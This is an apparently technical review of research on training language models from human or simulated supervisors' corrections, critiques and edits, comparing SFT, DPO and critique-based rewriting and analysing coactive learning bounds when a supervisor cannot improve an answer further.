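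Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, asked people only for slight improvements to a robot's planned path. The robots had tasks such as carrying a knife past a shopper at a checkout or moving a bowl of water without passing it over a laptop. If the path brought the knife too close to someone, the user could take hold of the arm and shift one point on the path. If the arm didn't allow this, the user could drag the point on a screen. Users could also look through the robot's other proposed paths and pick one better than its first choice.

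Five people trained a robot called Baxter on ten checkout tasks, stopping when they were satisfied, which took about five and a half minutes per task. These users and two others who trained a household robot averaged about three choices from the robot's list and two corrections of its path per task. After about five pieces of feedback, users rated the result above that of a system that was trained on experts' ratings and couldn't learn from users. Two of the Baxter users gave the expert-trained system low marks from the start, perhaps because they and the experts wanted different things.

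This is good evidence that someone can improve a movement they couldn't have demonstrated. But the users chose among the robot's proposals more often than they corrected them, and such a choice is a comparison. They relied more on moving the arm when tasks were hard. Jain and colleagues recommend moving the arm when all the top proposals are bad, or when a good proposal has a small mistake.

As with the Hopper's backflip, the users' only difficulty was control, since they knew that the knife should stay away from people.

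Jain and colleagues also tested what happens if the learner mistakes an improvement for the best possible answer. They scored the robot's first choice on a scale where 1 matches the best movement available. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the coactive learner averaged 0.89 on checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks. A method that treated every movement the user returned as ideal averaged 0.45 and 0.54, because it accumulated examples that contradicted one another. Developers who use SFT on partly corrected answers run a similar risk.

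### Simulated editors for language models

The perceptron's weighted sum of features is too simple for a language model, so Tucker and colleagues replaced it with DPO, treating each corrected answer as preferred to the original. In their extension of the theory, the regret is still small if the slack is small and the model learns to predict well which of two versions the supervisor prefers, but they can't give a formula for how fast a large neural network will learn this.

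They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on a helpful-assistant task, with a 13-billion-parameter model. Human editors would have been too expensive, so they used another language model to make the edits. They had trained this editor on existing preference data for the task, and they used its implicit reward to measure quality.

In the main experiments, the editor wrote five answers and returned the worst one that still beat the model's, so that the correction would be as small an improvement as possible. In other runs, the editor rewrote only the last few tokens of the model's answer, and the model improved even when the editor changed just five tokens. For comparison, a second group of models learned from pairs of their own answers, with the better answer in each pair identified without error using the editor's reward.

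GPT-4 then judged the trained models against the models they had started from, where 0.5 would mean no improvement.

| Training | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Corrections, some of them mistaken | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Comparisons | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Corrections did better on both tasks, although the editor was holding back its best answers. The bit count and the coactive bound would predict this result. But the two kinds of feedback drew on different abilities, because each correction brought in text from a model with extra training, while the comparisons could only rank what the learner had already written.

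The mistaken corrections came from cases where none of the editor's attempts beat the model's answer. Normally the researchers skipped these cases, as if a person had found nothing to improve. In the noisy runs, the editor returned its best attempt anyway, and training treated it as an improvement. As the model got better, the share of such mistakes grew to over 35% on summaries and over 45% on the assistant task.

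The rising error rate illustrates, on a small scale, the argument that corrections run out. If an editor gets one attempt and writes exactly as well as the model, about half its edits will make the answer worse. When the error rate reached 45%, the editor had little left to add. The model still kept improving, presumably because most edits made the answer better. In a smaller experiment on writing positive film reviews, models also kept learning with about 40% of the preferences reversed.

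These results don't show what happens once a model writes better than the editor. The learning curves used the editor's own reward, so an answer that was better in a way the editor didn't value would have earned no reward for it. GPT-4 was an outside judge, but it compared the trained models only with their starting points. It judged that corrections had made the models write more like the editor than comparisons had. That is an improvement while the editor is the better writer, but it could hold back a model that has surpassed the editor.

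### What only the supervisor knows

A supervisor can also know things the model doesn't, even if the model writes better letters. They may know that the meeting has moved to Thursday, or that their aunt hates being called "dear". In Shivaswamy and Joachims's account, the supervisor and the system need each other because the supervisor can't search through all the possible answers and the system doesn't know what the supervisor values.

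A smarter model would still need this kind of correction, because it would lack facts that only the supervisor knows. Comparisons can convey private knowledge too, but only if one of the two letters happens to contain "Thursday". The supervisor could put some of this knowledge in the prompt, but as Misra and colleagues point out, people don't list all their preferences and may not know them until they see a draft they dislike.

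Misra and colleagues simulated users with hidden style preferences that depended on the subject matter, such as bullet points for one kind of article and questions and answers for another. They trained a model on the users' edits, then measured how much a user still had to change, relative to the length of the model's answer. For summaries, the figure was 0.95 before training. SFT cut it to 0.54 when the users had corrected every fault in the training data, but only to 0.93 when they had corrected just some of the faults. DPO cut it to 0.83 with the partial edits but raised it to 1.08 with the complete ones.

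Using both methods together lowered the figure to 0.21 on complete edits and 0.36 on partial ones, so the edits clearly contained the hidden preferences. (For emails, DPO alone did at least as well as the combination.) The simulated users were larger models than the one they corrected, so this doesn't directly test a less able supervisor. But the researchers had told the users which style to apply, and the users would still have that advantage if the writing model were the stronger one.

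Private knowledge is harder to use when it concerns a single case. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an AI product drafted from conversations between doctors and patients and the doctors then edited. From 30,000 encounters, they estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain something the model had no way of knowing, such as a test result that never came up in the conversation. The edit improves the note, but a model that learns to imitate the edited note learns to report test results it hasn't seen, and will make them up for other patients.

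Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, using content from summaries that clinicians had written. They trained three small models on the edited versions with SFT. After training, the models' summaries covered more of what the clinicians' summaries contained, but they were less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

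The remedy was to undo the edits that the records didn't support and train on the rest. This kept much of the improvement and largely preserved accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than that of the model trained on all the edits. When the model was trained without the unsupported edits, they judged its summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine of the ten.

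## The case for pointing out faults and letting the model rewrite

A supervisor can also point out what is wrong with an answer and leave the repair to the model. The model writes one or more revisions, and the supervisor at most picks the best of them. On this view, someone who has run out of corrections can still teach the model by finding faults, because the model's own skill supplies the better text. (Developers sometimes go further and replace weak demonstrations with model-written ones, which leaves the supervisor with even less to write.)

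CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, compare ways of using human feedback to theories of evolution. Training on comparisons is Darwinian, because it can only favour good traits that some answer already has. Rewriting in response to criticism is Lamarckian, because each answer changes in response to criticism and training then passes the changes on. They liken direct editing by human experts to intelligent design.

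### What a critic has to know

A comparison can rest on an overall impression, but a critic has to find a specific fault and describe it well enough for the model to act on it. The critic doesn't have to know what should replace the faulty part. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) points out that saying what is wrong with a program often takes less work than fixing it, since a fix can involve reorganising the code, reading documentation and testing the result.

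Anyone who deliberately improves an answer must have noticed something to improve. So a supervisor's fault-finding limit, the quality above which they can't find faults, is at least as high as their editing limit. The gap depends on how often they notice faults they can't fix. The fault-finding limit may still be below their judging limit, since people sometimes prefer one answer to another without being able to say why.

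In the earlier example of a translation with 20 word choices, marking the two wrong words that the supervisor couldn't replace would cut the comparisons needed from as many as 434 to at most 62, and a good translator's second guess will often be right. But the supervisor has to notice that the words are wrong without being shown the right ones, which is harder than recognising the right ones when they see them.

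Critiques can also teach the model something that a correction leaves out. In *Coactive Critiquing*, Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017) give the example of a travel planner that suggests a visit to Central Park. The user replaces it with the Museum of Modern Art and explains that they prefer indoor activities in winter. From the change alone, the learner might infer that this user likes museums all year round. The explanation gives it a new feature, "indoors in winter", with its own weight. Teso and colleagues extend the regret bound for coactive learning to include critiques by adding a term, η, to the slack ξ in each round, where η is the part of the improvement's value that comes from features the learner doesn't have yet. As long as important features are missing, the bound doesn't guarantee that regret will shrink to zero. A good critique supplies the missing feature that matters most.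 However, the user still provides an improved version in every round, so the bound doesn't cover a supervisor who can only criticise.

### Imitation learning from Language Feedback

Chen and colleagues developed a training method called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). One of their examples is a request for a function that adds up every other number in a list.

1. The model writes an answer. In this case, its program wrongly adds up all the numbers.
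2. A person writes feedback, explaining that the program should skip every other number and suggesting that it go through the list in steps of two.
3. A model that can follow feedback reads the task, the program and the feedback, and writes several revisions.
4. A program or another model selects the best revision. For code, unit tests (automatic checks with known results) weed out revisions that still don't work.
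5. The original model learns from the selected revision by SFT. The feedback is no longer in the prompt, so the model learns to write the revised program at the first attempt.

For the code experiments, the researchers used a model with 6 billion parameters and a set of 974 Python tasks for beginners. They collected feedback on tasks that the model had failed to solve in 30 attempts. A second copy of the model learned to repair programs from 44 human-written examples and then tried 128 more tasks. It produced at least one working revision for 61% of them, which gave the researchers 78 programs to train on. They then tested the trained models on 100 tasks.

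| Training data | Correct at first attempt | Correct within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Model-written revisions (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

With so few tasks, the 3-point lead over human-written repairs could easily be chance, but letting the model do the repairs clearly did little harm. The researchers think the reference solutions did badly because they looked less like the programs the model would write itself. When another language model wrote both the feedback and the revisions, the first-attempt success rate was at most 25%, so the human feedback helped.

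Chen and colleagues also tried ILF on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator described the most important shortcoming of a model's summary and also wrote an ideal summary. A language model then wrote five revisions of its summary and selected the one it judged to have followed the feedback best. Summaries from GPT-3 models trained on the selected revisions beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for models trained on the annotators' own summaries. The difference is again small, but the annotators' summaries were better than the revisions, so one might have expected the opposite.

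Using a reward model trained on human comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model raised the win rate considerably, to 50.8%, about level with people's summaries. Applying the same selection to a model without ILF also beat every method that relied on fine-tuning alone, although generating 64 summaries for each post takes far more computing.

These experiments test only critics who could make the repairs themselves. In the code study, annotators chose programs that looked easy to correct, had to explain how to fix each one, and wrote a working repair themselves. The results show that a model can take over repairs from people who could have made them.

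### Marking errors instead of correcting them

Translation researchers had already asked whether people could save time by marking errors instead of correcting them. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten participants, most of them students of translation or interpreting, work on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Each participant corrected 100 sentences and marked the wrong words in another 100. For a third set of 100, they could choose either method.

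Correcting a translated sentence took people about five times as long as marking its errors. It required 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. People also changed things that didn't need changing when they made corrections. They left only 0.3% of the translations untouched, compared with 26% when marking errors.

Training on the markings raised the translation model's probability of producing unmarked words and lowered its probability of producing marked ones. The model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 23.9 to 24.6. Training on all the corrections gave the same score. A fifth of the corrections took about as much work as all the markings, and training on that fifth gave a score of 24.1.

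In a small human evaluation, 64% of translations from the model trained on markings were at least as good as the original model's, compared with 65.2% for the model trained on corrections. Corrections did somewhat better when ties are excluded, improving 49.1% of translations compared with 43.0% for markings. Markings also can't show a missing word or a problem with word order. But correctors missed some errors too, such as a wrong software name, perhaps because they were focused on more obvious errors.

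Kreutzer and colleagues trained on the marks directly, without asking for a rewrite. CH-Wang and colleagues added the rewrite. Their annotators read two long answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and said which answer was better. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone, presumably because annotators spend most of their time reading.

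The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers used each version and the next as a preference pair. In human evaluations, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on the annotators' choices between answers. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a gap of this size means the higher-rated model wins about 73% of the time. The advantage held when both models were trained on the same number of pairs. The margin of error is wide because there were only 263 comparisons in total.

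SFT alone on the final revisions did not improve the model's rating, which was 1377 against 1383 for the untrained model. Nobody had checked that each revision was an improvement. As with partial edits, using such revisions in preference pairs seems safer than training the model to imitate them.

### Critiques in newer training methods

Comparisons and other rewards are of little use until the model comes up with a good answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to help the model reach one. The model makes an attempt, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes a successful second attempt more likely as a response to the original question, without the critique.

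The details of the reward matter. DeepSeek's formula compares each answer with the average of its group. If critiques help the model so much that all 16 revisions are correct, each one is exactly average and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts:

A = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If two of the 16 first attempts were correct, each correct revision now gets a value of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. If all the first attempts failed, each correct revision gets 1.

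In a second method, the model learns to predict the critiques as well as to earn rewards. The table compares both methods with reinforcement learning from rewards alone, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. All scores are for first attempts without a critique.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
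| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. When the researchers replaced the critiques with a bare statement that the answer was right or wrong, learning from revisions worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and could presumably have solved many of these problems itself. The experiment therefore tested a strong model teaching a weaker one, while the argument about supervision concerns supervisors who are weaker than the model they teach.

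Wang and colleagues used their human critiques and edits to train two 70-billion-parameter models, one to criticise answers and another to revise them. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions from users, the pair raised another model's score from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain within the margin of error. The score reached 92.7 with many more drafts and critiques per question and a further model to choose among the results. In a small blind test, human annotators preferred the improved answers in 16 cases and the originals in 7, with 21 ties.

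Critiques helped the editor on difficult questions. On Arena Hard, a version of the editor trained without them scored 84.5, slightly below the original model's unedited 85.0, while an otherwise identical editor that saw critiques scored 86.4. On an easier benchmark, the editor did better without critiques. The original model also improved after supervised fine-tuning on the edited versions of its own answers, scoring 88.4 on Arena Hard without any critic or editor when it answered.

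### Seeing a fault without knowing the fix

Supervisors who can't correct a model's answers can still help by criticizing them, but only if a critique is useful when the critic doesn't know the fix. To test this, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Two models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of help. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

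| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Feedback that identified the problem gave the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, about 70% of the benefit of feedback that explained how to fix it. For Qwen3-8B, it gave only about half. This supports the idea that a strong model needs less help with the repair. But the feedback came from the model that had planted the errors, so it was never wrong about where they were. A person reading an unfamiliar answer could be.

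The larger model also fixed most of the errors without help, so a critic could add less. Feedback had more room to help with problems raised by real users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took complaints from 1,000 real conversations, after removing those that only reflected personal taste. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. These estimates are rougher because the model that checked the fixes often disagreed with human annotators on the real conversations, though it agreed well with them on the planted errors.

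So users do notice faults that a strong model overlooks. Some may have run the code or tried the advice and seen it fail, which doesn't require being able to write a better answer. But if a fault has no visible consequences and the supervisor doesn't know enough to spot it, they won't point it out. If asked for a critique anyway, they may object to something that was fine, and the model may make the answer worse by acting on the objection.

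### When the model can't make the repair

A correct critique helps only if the model can act on it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, a second model that knew the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing it. On AIME competition problems, the best models still fell 15–25% short of what they could have achieved by following all the feedback. On graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3–8%. In most of the remaining errors, the feedback was clear but the model failed to use it.

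These models were from the first half of 2025, and the researchers saw signs that newer ones made better use of detailed feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that the gains from a method much like Song and colleagues' grow with the size of the model, and that with weaker models the method could do worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. This pattern fits the argument, which is about strong models.

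How hard a rewrite is depends on the faults as well as the model. Chen and colleagues found that their repair model succeeded less often as the feedback mentioned more bugs. A model may also fail to make the edits at all. After SFT on human edits, Wang and colleagues' editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even though the critiques named clear problems. Human edits usually leave most of the text alone, so a model can match them well by copying most of it. Further training with a reward model that penalised unchanged answers fixed the problem.

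### Judging the revisions

Someone or something still has to decide whether a revision is better. Unit tests did this for Chen and colleagues' programs, but their summaries had no such test. The model that selected summary revisions beat a random choice only 56% of the time, while choosing the longest revision would have done so 65% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a more serious problem when they showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two revisions of the same answer, one made with feedback and one without. Gemini usually preferred the revision made without feedback, even though those revisions fixed the targeted problem less often. The exception was Qwen3-8B's revisions of answers with planted errors, where Gemini preferred the ones made with feedback.

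A judge may reasonably prefer the other revision if both fixed the problem and that one is better written, so the researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't. In the real conversations, the judge chose the fixed version in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. With planted errors it did better, at 55% and 81%. A developer who used this judge to label training pairs would often teach the model to prefer the answer that was still wrong.

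One reason seems to be that revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which appealed to the judge. Another is that models were worse at judging revisions when they couldn't fix the error themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it could have fixed unaided, and 72.2% for errors it would have needed feedback to fix. The second figure is still far better than chance, which fits the idea that a model can judge answers it can't improve, but its judgement was weaker on the problems it had trouble fixing.

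The judge in these comparisons didn't see the feedback. When the researchers gave a model the description of a planted error and asked whether a revision had fixed it, its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. A supervisor who has found a fault could likewise check whether the revision fixed it, which is easier than comparing two long answers. But this check won't reveal new mistakes elsewhere in the revision, and the annotators said they couldn't rule them out.

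AI assistants could raise the writing, editing and judging limits together, but the outcome depends on the assistant and on how people use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check the facts that an AI fact-checker was least sure about. When people saw the evidence the AI had found, the combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Showing them the AI's verdicts and confidence, however, made them rely on it too much. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues compared groups of raters with and without suggested answers from a model. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7% with suggestions and 62.5% without. But on questions that the model got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy was 20.6% with suggestions and 36.7% without, so the suggestions made them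 less likely to catch its mistakes.

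## What learning guarantees remain when the supervisor cannot improve an answer

The coactive learning theory of Shivaswamy and Joachims guarantees that a learner's answers approach the best possible ones if each correction closes a fraction α of the remaining gap, apart from an allowance called the slack. A supervisor with an editing limit can't keep meeting that condition as the answers get better.

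### An editing limit in the coactive bound

Suppose the best answer to every question is worth 100, and the supervisor can raise any answer to 60 but no further. If α is 0.2, each correction has to close a fifth of the gap between the answer's value and 100.

| Value of the answer | Gap to the best answer | Improvement required | Improvement possible | Slack | Slack divided by α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
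| 40 | 60 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 |

Once answers pass 50, the supervisor can still improve them, but starts to fall short of the required improvement. The last column matters because the bound on average regret includes the average slack divided by α. At 55, this adds 20 to the bound. At 60, it adds 40, which is the whole remaining gap. The theory then guarantees only that the average shortfall is at most 40 plus a positive number, even though we already know it is 40.

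Choosing a smaller α doesn't help. α appears only in the analysis, so we can set it to any value. At 0.05, the supervisor meets the condition until answers reach about 58. But from 60 upwards the possible improvement is zero, so the slack is α times the gap. When we divide the slack by α, the result is the gap itself, whatever the value of α.

The learner also learns nothing when the supervisor returns the answer unchanged, because its update is zero. A more powerful learner would have the same problem, because the bound Tucker and colleagues derived for all learners, including neural networks, has the same slack term.

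All this assumes the supervisor leaves good answers alone. If they replace an answer worth 70 with one worth 60, the slack rises to 16 and adds 80 to the bound, far more than the remaining gap of 30. The update is also no longer zero, and it moves the weights in the wrong direction.

### What the theory still guarantees

A weaker guarantee does survive. The proof of the coactive bound first shows that the supervisor's improvements over T rounds add up to at most 2R‖w\*‖√T, and this step doesn't involve the best possible answer at all. Suppose the supervisor raises every answer below 60 to exactly 60 and leaves the others unchanged. Their improvement in each round is then the answer's shortfall from 60, so the average shortfall from 60 is at most

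2R‖w\*‖ / √T

If R is 1 and ‖w\*‖ is 100, the average shortfall is at most 10 points after 400 rounds and 1 point after 40,000. Corrections therefore bring the model's answers up to the level at which the supervisor can no longer improve them. They may get better than that, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) developed a theory for experts who can make only small improvements. One of their examples is planning a tour that visits every point on a map. The expert knows the true length of each link, but improves the tour only through small changes, such as replacing two links at a time. The expert may reach a tour that no such change can shorten, even though a completely different tour would be much shorter.

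Their theory therefore counts the expert's edits instead of measuring the distance from the best answer. It assumes that each edit adds at least κ to the answer's value, because the expert won't bother with anything smaller. In one version of the learning method, the more edits an expert makes to an answer, the more the learner changes its weights. The total number of edits over all rounds is then at most

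4R²‖w\*‖² / κ²

If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1 and κ is 0.1, the expert makes at most 400 edits, however many problems there are, and accepts the rest of the answers unchanged. But an expert accepts an answer both when it is excellent and when they can't see how to improve it, and makes no edits in either case.

The result also requires that the program proposing the tours has already made every small change that would improve the tour under its current weights. Goetschalckx and colleagues ran one simulation that broke this condition, because the expert could reorder three moves at once while the program looked only two moves ahead. The expert would have kept finding improvements even if the learner had known their preferences perfectly. So an expert's continued edits may be making up for a poor search, and the learner may have little left to learn about what the expert wants.

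### Carrying lessons over to harder questions

The calculation above used the same editing limit for every question, but most supervisors can improve answers to some questions and not others. Shivaswamy and Joachims's learner uses one set of weights for all questions, so correcting its answers to easy questions can also change its answers to hard ones.

Suppose the value of a scientific report depends on clarity, factual accuracy and sound statistics. A supervisor corrects the writing and the facts in short reports, and the learner comes to give clarity and accuracy the right weight. The supervisor can't improve long reports, but the learner applies the same weights to them and may choose a report that is clearer and more accurate than anything the supervisor could have produced. If the supervisor never corrects the statistics, though, the learner's weight on sound statistics stays at zero,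 and it has no reason to prefer them in a report of any length.

This kind of transfer can help a great deal, but the general bound doesn't reflect it because the bound must also hold for Shivaswamy and Joachims's series of unrelated questions, where 999 perfect corrections would still leave the learner guessing on question 1,000. Language models are unlikely to face anything so extreme, but experiments are needed to measure how much transfers from easy questions to hard ones.

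### Learning from users' edits

Misra and colleagues instead treat editing as a random process. Given a prompt x, the starting model writes a draft y, and the user turns it into y′, which may be identical to y, with probability q(y′ | x, y). The developer trains a new model on many such triples. The aim is for users to make only small edits to the new model's answers.

The theory doesn't use an independent measure of quality. If c(x, y) is the average size of the edit that users make to an answer, the model to aim for is

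π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β controls how much the edits count. With a β of 0.1, an answer with an average edit cost of 0.3 keeps about 5% of the weight it would have had if users had left it alone.

This target is sensible when users know what they want and can write it. When the model outclasses the supervisor, the target itself is limited by what the supervisor can improve. If the supervisor leaves one answer worth 70 and another worth 95 unchanged, both count as needing no edits, and the target model favors the better answer no more than the starting model does.

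Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about the user. One is the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

If the target model is four times as likely to write y′ as y, a user shown y must be four times as likely to change it to y′ as a user shown y′ is to change it to y. Users can make mistakes under this assumption, as long as their edits keep this ratio.

The other assumption is that the user turns any draft they receive into the best answer with probability at least γ_min, where γ_min is greater than zero. The best answer is the one the target model is most likely to write. γ_min can be small, but a user who can never write the best answer doesn't meet the assumption.

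### Imitating the edits

Under these assumptions, Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing shrinks the distance between the model's answers and the target to at most 1 − γ_min times its starting value. They measure distance as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. If the starting model is 0.5 away from the target, the edited answers are at most 0.1 away when γ_min is 0.8, and at most 0.4 away when it is 0.2.

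The first theorem applies this to SFT on the edited answers. More data brings the model closer to what users write, but users' edits may fall short of the target, and more data doesn't reduce the error this causes. If γ_min were zero, the guaranteed distance would be 0.5, the same as without training. This is a worst case, since a user who never writes the single best answer may still make most answers much better.

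The developer can also collect edits to the new model's answers and train again. Ignoring sampling error, each cycle multiplies the distance by 1 − γ_min, so if γ_min is 0.2, ten cycles reduce a distance of 0.5 to about 0.05. If γ_min is 0.01, halving the distance takes 69 cycles. If γ_min is zero, more cycles are not guaranteed to reduce the distance at all.

### Treating the edits as preferences

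The second theorem covers DPO trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a draft and its edit. Its error bound has no γ_min term, so with enough data the model can get arbitrarily close to the target, even if the user's edits are small.

To see why, take any two answers y and y′ that appear together in the data. Either the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The balance equation fixes the odds between these two cases:

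odds that the user changed y to y′ = exp((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with lower edit costs in place of higher scores, and DPO is designed to fit it. DPO therefore learns from the direction of the edits, even if no single edit reaches the best answer.

In return, the theorem requires good coverage, meaning the training pairs must reveal the differences between the models that training could produce. If two candidate models behave identically on emails and differ only on legal letters, edits to emails can't show which is better.

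The coverage condition also depends on the user more than the theorem implies. Misra and colleagues define it using pairs of one answer from the starting model and one from the target model, and the proof treats users' edits as pairs of this kind. Under the balance equation, that is correct only if users replace every draft with a fresh answer drawn from the target model. Someone who fixes one fault at a time produces pairs of nearly identical answers, and may rarely or never pair a poor answer with an excellent one. A weak editor is therefore a problem for DPO too, because their edits provide less of the coverage it needs.

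### A user who never writes the best answer

The proof for DPO uses only the balance equation and not γ_min, so it might seem to cover a user who can't write the best answer, y\*. Multiplying out the equation shows what this would require of them:

q(y\* | x, y) · π\*(y | x) = q(y | x, y\*) · π\*(y\* | x)

The left-hand side is zero because the user never turns any draft into y\*, so the right-hand side must be zero too. Since the target model gives y\* a positive probability, this means the user never changes y\* into anything else.

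The supervisor has to keep correcting answers below their editing limit and leave every answer above it alone. This condition requires good judgement as well as the ability to edit. A cautious user might meet it by leaving alone whatever they don't understand. A Go teacher who sometimes replaced AlphaGo's famous move with a conventional one would fail to meet it. Because the teacher never makes the opposite change, every pair containing the famous move would mark it as the worse choice, and training with DPO on more data would only reinforce the mistake.

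Even a user with perfect judgement wouldn't give DPO any evidence about the answers above their limit. The user never edits an answer across that limit in either direction, so no pair contains an answer from each side. DPO can learn to rank the answers within the user's reach, but any ranking beyond that has to come from generalisation.

The size of the edits is more useful here, because leaving an answer unchanged still gives information by setting the edit size to zero. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for training with edit size as a penalty needs neither the balance equation nor γ_min, though the starting model must produce answers that need little editing often enough for the method to learn about them. By accepting answers better than any they could write, a cautious user could therefore pull the model towards such answers. But this relies on the user's judgement, and they still can't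 distinguish an answer worth 70 from one worth 95. If they are overconfident, they will edit excellent answers, and training will penalise those answers. Misra and colleagues didn't test this method because it was difficult to implement.

### Strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues' experiment with hidden style preferences compared SFT and DPO. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the drafts, and a Qwen model with 32 billion played the user. The training data had 20,000 examples for summaries and 10,000 for emails. A "strong" user applied every preference on a list to each draft, while a "weak" user applied only some of them, picked at random. In the theory's terms, the strong user has a higher γ_min.

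The strong user then edited the trained models' answers to 200 new prompts, regardless of which user had supplied the training data. The table shows the average edit costs for emails alongside the figures already given for summaries.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
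| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

SFT did worse with the weak user's edits on both tasks, as the first theorem would suggest. DPO did no worse with the weak user's edits, and on emails it beat SFT whichever user supplied the data.

But with the strong user's summaries, DPO did worse than no training. It also did worse when Misra and colleagues replaced the test user with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model; the cost was 0.97 after DPO and 0.85 without training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetitions before measuring, but the repetition suggests that training had damaged the models in ways the theory does not account for.

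DPO's advantage on the weak user's summaries is also uncertain. The SFT result varied widely across three runs, and with the Llama test user the two methods scored nearly the same (0.77 for SFT and 0.78 for DPO). The email results are better evidence that models learn more from partial edits when trained on preferences.

Since neither SFT nor DPO was always better, Misra and colleagues also tried keeping several trained models and choosing among them during use, based on how much the user edited each one's answers. Across the four settings, this approach was at most 0.16 behind the best method, while SFT alone was up to 0.58 behind and DPO alone up to 0.87.

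The weak user makes less effort than the strong one but is equally skilled. It knows what the finished text should look like and could apply any preference on the list. It leaves out different preferences each time, so every preference appears somewhere in the training data. By contrast, a supervisor who can't recognise a statistical error will miss it in every report, so collecting more of their edits won't add the missing correction to the data. The experiment therefore supports using DPO for partial edits by capable users, but it doesn't test a supervisor who has reached the limit of their editing ability.

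### Human edits of machine translations

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, compared the two uses of edits on real human corrections. They had 7,000 English sentences with German translations and 9,290 with Russian ones. Existing translation systems had produced the translations, and human editors had then checked them. The researchers trained a different model on the results, using SFT alone, a close relative of DPO alone, or both in sequence. The table shows scores on an automatic measure of translation quality.

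| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Editors' versions | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Model before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| After SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| After preference training | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| After SFT, then preference training | 97.5 | 94.4 |

SFT brought the model to about the editors' level in both languages. Preference training alone worked well for German but badly for Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the sentence it was given. Preference training makes the edited version more probable relative to the draft, but if the model would hardly ever write either, it can keep producing something else. SFT makes the edited version itself more probable, which is presumably why the two methods work better together.

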